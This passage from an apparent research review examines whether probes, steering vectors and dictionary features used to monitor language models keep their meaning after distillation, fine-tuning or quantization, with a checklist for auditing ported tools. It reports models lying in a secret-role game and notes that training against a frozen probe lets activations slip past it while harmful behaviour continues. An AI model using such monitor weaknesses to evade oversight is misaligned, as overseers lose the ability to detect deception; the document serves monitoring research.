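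Syed suggests that the target models may be easy to disturb near the direction of the misbehaviour. The vectors' lengths could also explain the result. If mapping made the vectors longer, random vectors of that length would disturb the model more than the controls for the model's own vector did.

This is more plausible because Syed steered only at the last layer and on the last token of the prompt. No later layer uses that activation, so steering there can directly change only the first token of the answer. If that token would have begun a block of code, any disturbance large enough to replace it could prevent the rest of the code from following.

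The maps may also have been poor, because Syed used the same 115 prompts throughout, far fewer than the number of coordinates in an activation. The experiment shows that these vectors weren't specific, but better maps between the same models might produce specific ones.

Random controls matter most when success means that a behaviour stops, because there are many ways to stop a behaviour and it is harder to produce one by accident. When Syed added the vectors to the original models, only Qwen wrote more stray code, and only in 14 answers instead of 4. Vitenko's direction passed this kind of test in the source model, where reversing it at a quarter of the usual strength nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs per answer, from 28.7 to 53.2. It would be useful to know whether reversing the mapped direction also increases doubt in the larger models.

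### What retuning can hide

A vector's length means little outside the model it came from. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so typical deviations differ by a factor of more than 600. Several studies therefore ignore the mapped vector's length and make the push a fixed fraction $a$ of the current activation's length:

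$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction still needs tuning. Vitenko used 0.75 for the 8B and 30B models and 1.5 for the 235B model. At 2, the 235B model fell into loops, and 39% of its answers to competition problems reached the token limit. Huang and colleagues chose strengths by hand for four of their concepts. For one of these, Llama 2 needed a strength of 4 with its own vector, 8 with Qwen2's and 1.5 with Llama 3.1's.

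The choice of layer matters too, though perhaps it doesn't need to be as exact. Vitenko steered each model at a layer about 70% of the way through the network. In the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 of 36 gave similar results, while the effect at layer 18 was too weak.

Retuning the strength is necessary, but it can make a poor transfer look like a good one. If the mapped vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal direction, it gives only half the intended push at equal strength. Doubling the strength restores the full push, but also adds a push perpendicular to the ideal direction that is 1.7 times as large. With a cosine of 0.8, the strength has to rise by only a quarter, and the perpendicular push is 0.75 times the intended one. After retuning, both vectors push the target behaviour equally hard and differ only in what else they change.

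Some behaviours also level off as steering strength increases, which hides weak transfers even when the strength is not retuned. In a separate run on the 1.7B model, halving the strength reduced the token saving only from 32.2% to 29.8%. A mapped vector that steered half as strongly as intended might therefore have saved nearly as many tokens as a perfect one.

The similar savings across Vitenko's four models partly result from the tuning. Vitenko considered strengths that lowered accuracy only a little on development questions, then picked the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The failure of random directions still shows that the vector works, but the close agreement between 30% and 35% isn't evidence that it works equally well at every size.

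One remedy is to avoid tuning anything for the mapped vector. Sudakov and colleagues did this in one of their refusal tests, using the strength that suited the target model's own vector. The results varied widely across model pairs and layer-matching methods.

A fairer remedy is to compare the vectors at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do. Compared this way, mapped vectors for truthfulness and sentiment had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Better maps might close some of this gap. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about the concepts.

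## How can one tell whether a ported tool still means the same thing?

No single score is enough. A fair comparison of steering effects, for example, doesn't show whether a feature still fires on the right texts. One has to combine several checks and run them in both the old and new models, because a label may have been wrong before the tool was ported. In Tsatsos's October 2026 study, probes for harmful requests kept nearly all of their accuracy in new models, but they had never measured quite what their label described.

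### Old probes in eight new models

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. The prompts fall into eight groups, such as figurative language and historical events, and every group contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a type of prompt. Tsatsos then applied the probes, with the same weights and scaling, to a version of each base model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to the developer's own chat version.

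The table gives the AUC on XSTest. "Rotation" is the angle between the old and new models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in its own base model | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Same probe in the distilled model | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| New probe trained on the distilled model | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.958 |
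| Rotation, distilled model | 34.9° | 35.1° | 31.2° | 30.5° |
| Same probe in the chat model | 0.872 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| New probe trained on the chat model | 0.899 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.948 |
| Rotation, chat model | 33.6° | 24.2° | 17.4° | 17.1° |

The changes in AUC, from −0.011 to +0.027, make the transfer look slightly better than it was, because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart in all eight successors than in the base models. The old probe always did worse than a new one trained on the same successor, but only by 0.006 to 0.033. The test set is small, and for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B the uncertainty range includes a drop of 0.045 from the base model's score.

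The rotation had little to do with safety in particular. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Sampling noise doesn't explain the angles either, since correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

### Why a rotated direction still separates the classes

Picture the safe and unsafe prompts as two round clouds of points with the same spread in every direction. Let $d'$ be the distance between their centres, measured in units of that spread. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC of the best probe is

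$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A probe that points at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres sees them only $d'\cos\theta$ apart. The spread along the probe is the same as before, so the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation.

The new probe for distilled Llama has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. The safety direction turned by 35 degrees, and the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the old probe should have a $d'$ of 1.71 and an AUC of 0.886. A 35-degree rotation should therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.04.

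The old probe scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles.

Real clouds aren't round, which could account for the difference. Suppose the centres are 2 apart along the first coordinate, which is the only one the old probe uses, and fine-tuning adds a gap of 1.2 along the second. The line between the centres turns by 31 degrees, but the gap along the first coordinate is still 2. If the spread is 1 along both coordinates, a new probe can combine them to get a separation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.2^2} = 2.33$. The old probe's separation is 2/2.33, or 86%, of the new one's, which is the cosine of 31 degrees. If the spread along the second coordinate is 3, the added gap is small relative to the noise. The new probe's separation is then only $\sqrt{2^2 + (1.2/3)^2} = 2.04$, and the old probe's is 98% of that.

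The evidence for the surplus is limited, though. It comes from four models, the estimate for each has an uncertainty of at least 10 percentage points, and in the chat models the surplus was positive for two and negative for the other two.

### What the good score hides

A probe for harmful requests is useful only if it detects more than alarming words. To test this, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone, without any data from inside the model. The best of these, which counted short sequences of characters, scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes.

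The second test set came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models refuse too readily. It had 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are safe and 655 toxic ones. The text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the base-model probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probes led by 0.20 on the largest model but by only 0.03 on Llama, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. When Tsatsos replaced the safe requests with ordinary instructions, the same probes scored 0.944 to 0.998. So the same probe can look nearly perfect or barely better than a text-only classifier, depending on the choice of harmless examples.

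At their default cut-off, the probes in the base models caught 59 to 81% of the toxic requests, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of the requests that only sound harmful, as mentioned in the first section. Some of these false alarms may be errors in the benchmark, which relied on moderation labels. Still, "sounds harmful" would be a more accurate label for these probes than "harmful", in both the old and new models.

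### How much depends on the training

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested the probes on the checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, and their AUC changed by at most 0.002. But these models' activations had barely changed (cosines of 0.9998 or more, against 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation), so the probes were very likely to keep working. The checkpoints all came from one project, so they don't show that reinforcement learning always changes activations this little.

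Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar pattern when they followed probes through the training stages of OLMo 2, an open model. They chose a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model increased false alarms almost sixfold, while the later preference and reinforcement learning stages raised them by only about 5% each. The supervised stage also changed the prompt format from raw text to a chat template, so the new weights may not explain the whole increase.

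*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports worse results. It tested frozen probes on two chat models after quantization and after light fine-tuning with small add-on weights. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of the tests on quantized models, but in 43% of those with ordinary add-ons and 54% of those with add-ons trained on a quantized model. The contrast with Tsatsos is surprising because these updates are much lighter than distillation.

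The purpose of the probes is part of the explanation. Probes for personal information suffered such a loss in 57% of Duan's tests, and two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained specifically to handle personal information differently. The most stable probes, with a loss in 8% of tests, were trained on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used. Duan also included results from six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best in the base model. A good result for one concept at one well-chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that probes for other concepts or at other layers will remain accurate.

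If developers train a model to lower a fixed probe's score, the probe soon stops working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) attributes this to the activations crossing the probe's boundary while the harmful behaviour continues.

### Did the tool break or did the model change?

A falling score can be hard to interpret, as Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) show with a truth probe in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They fitted the probe on 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, then kept it frozen while they trained the chat model Qwen3-14B on invented documents about a fictional AI company. After this training, the model treated the company as real, along with other things that don't exist.

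On statements like these, the probe still had an AUC of 0.968 to 0.985 after the training. But its average AUC at separating real people, companies and objects from fictional or made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Retesting the probe only on its original material would have shown almost no change.

The model itself had changed. When asked, it now gave the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A truth probe ought to register that change, so part of the fall may correctly reflect the model's confusion. But the probe's readings don't match the model's answers. In the answers, belief in real things stayed at about 91%, while belief in made-up ones rose from about 6% to 60%. The probe's readings fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. The probe detected that something was wrong, but its readings aren't a reliable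 measure of what the model believes.

The update method also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the probe's AUC fell only to 0.75. On Llama-3.3-70B, even direct training hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.84 to 0.82. But the average gap between the probe's readings for real and made-up things shrank from 29 points to 11, a loss of contrast that may not show up in AUC because it measures only ranking.

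### Five checks, in order

These results suggest a sequence of checks, whose order matters because a failure at one step changes how to interpret the next. For instance, if a dictionary no longer fits the new model at all, a feature's failure to activate is not evidence about whether its label still applies.

The first check is fit, which needs only unlabelled text. For a dictionary, one can compare explained variance and L0 in the old and new models. A probe doesn't reconstruct anything, so one can instead run a stored set of harmless prompts once through each model and count how many score above the old cut-off. With 1,000 prompts and a cut-off that should flag 1% of them, one expects 10 flags, give or take about 3, so this check would usually detect a doubling in the flag rate but not a 20% rise.

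The cut-off is easy to leave unchecked because a probe's AUC can look fine even when its old cut-off no longer works. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version, false alarms rose from 1% to 15% of harmless prompts, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two releases of the chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Choosing a new cut-off on the stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine cases of their first test series.

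A new cut-off works well only if all the scores have shifted by about the same amount. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) found that, in simulated scores, a new cut-off recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17 to 37% when the signal itself grew weaker. Comparing each prompt's old and new scores shows which of these has happened. It does not test whether the tool still means the same thing. Good reconstruction doesn't establish this either, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well after its single features have stopped working, as happened with the self-trained Pythia models.

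The next step is to test the tool on labelled examples in both models. The examples should include lookalikes, such as harmless requests with alarming words, and should match the material and prompt format people will use the tool on. A text-only classifier should be tested on the same examples as a baseline. The test takes a few hundred examples, and most of the work is writing good lookalikes.

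This check is only as good as the labels. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), for example, labels deception by what an AI agent did, so a signal that predicts those labels isn't direct evidence that the agent intended to deceive. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

The third check is therefore a causal test, in which one strengthens and suppresses the feature in both models and compares the effect with that of random directions of the same length, since some mapped steering vectors did no better than those. What the result means depends on the controls. For example, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares the ten most common deception features with 100 random groups of ten, but the random groups seem to come from the same collection of 112 deception features. If so, the comparison can show that the top ten are special among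 deception features, but not that deception features differ from unrelated ones.

The causal check requires generating a few hundred answers for every steering strength and every control. With 200 answers, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A feature can also fail the check even if its label is right, because it can detect something well without causing it on its own. Bricken and colleagues found a sleeper-agent feature with a fair label, for example, but they had to suppress at least ten similar features to stop the behaviour.

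The fourth check is to build a new tool on the successor and compare it with the old one. If the new tool works and the old one doesn't, the successor still contains the information, but the old tool no longer points at it. This was usually the case in Duan's tests, where retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A linear map fitted without labels also repaired all 111 failed cases that Duan tried to repair, but a case counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or reached an AUC of 0.70. Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate was often still wrong after such repairs, so the cut-off also needs resetting.

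It makes more sense to compare a single ported dictionary feature with a new probe for the same concept than with a new dictionary. Training a probe takes very little compute once the labelled examples exist. Training a dictionary takes a lot, and because dictionaries vary with the random seed, the new one may lack a matching feature even if the model hasn't changed.

Comparing the directions of the old and new tools requires a baseline, because two directions estimated from different samples never agree perfectly. For a direction that is the difference between two averages, Varshney gives the cosine to expect between estimates from two halves of the same data:

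$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per class, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of a single coordinate. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 examples per class, $\kappa$ was 627 and the expected cosine was 0.994. With 89 examples per class, the expected cosine would be about 0.98. A direction that Varshney rebuilt from a 4-bit copy of the model had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, so it had turned more than noise would explain. For the 8-bit copy, the cosine was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no movement.

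A tool trained directly on the new model can also have the same faults as a ported one. On OR-Bench, the probes that Tsatsos trained directly on the distilled models beat the transferred ones by at most 0.022, so the transfer had little to do with the mediocre scores. Training a probe on XSTest fits it to a particular kind of unsafe prompt, whichever model it is used on.

Finally, one can write a label from new examples. Someone who hasn't seen the old label reads texts on which the feature fires in the successor, at weak as well as strong activations, and describes what they have in common. One then tests how well the old label predicts where the feature fires. A language model can do both steps for one feature in a few dozen queries, but a whole dictionary is a large job. Because the method starts from texts on which the feature fires, only the labelled examples can reveal texts on which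 it should fire but doesn't.

### An imagined "deception" feature

Suppose a dictionary built for one chat model has a feature labelled "deception", and an auditor wants to use that feature to detect lies by the model's successor.

A feature's label may be wrong even before the feature is ported, so it needs checking in the old model too. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), language models played a game in which lying about a secret role helped them win. Most features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate while the model lied. On Llama 3.3 70B, the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model still lied, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The team calls the findings preliminary, and lying in a game with secret roles may count as role-play rather than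 deception.

The auditor runs all five checks in both models and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration:

| | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the dictionary | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Active features per token | 100 | 106 |
| AUC, stories about liars against other stories | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The same test with a text-only classifier | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUC, the model's own lies against its honest answers | 0.57 | 0.58 |
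| Rate of lying before any intervention | 60% | 60% |
| Rate of lying with the feature suppressed | 59% | 58% |
| Rate of lying with a random feature suppressed | 60% | 59% |
| AUC of a new probe on the model's own lies | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Label written without seeing the old one | Stories about betrayal | Stories about betrayal, warnings about scams |

The ported feature barely responds when the model itself lies, and suppressing it has no more effect than suppressing a random feature. The auditor would have missed this if they had checked only that the dictionary still fits and that the feature recognises stories about liars as well as it did before. A classifier that sees only the words does nearly as well on those stories.

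Porting did not cause this, since the old model shows the same pattern. The feature has kept its meaning, which was always closer to "text about deception" than to "the model is deceiving someone". The auditor can still use it to find such texts, under a new label that also covers scam warnings.

If the feature had scored 0.85 on the old model's lies and 0.58 on the successor's, the new probe's score would have been the most useful result. A score of 0.86 would show that the successor still separates lies from honest answers, so a linear map or further training might make the feature work again. If the new probe had also failed, the successor might represent lying differently or tell different lies. The auditor could tell which by running both sets of lies through both models, much as Bricken and colleagues varied the model and the data separately.

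The new probe would be the better starting point for a lie detector, but it needs the same checks. If the model lied only when the prompt gave it a reason to, the probe may be detecting that reason rather than the lie. Running the probe on prompts that offer the same reason but get honest answers would test this.
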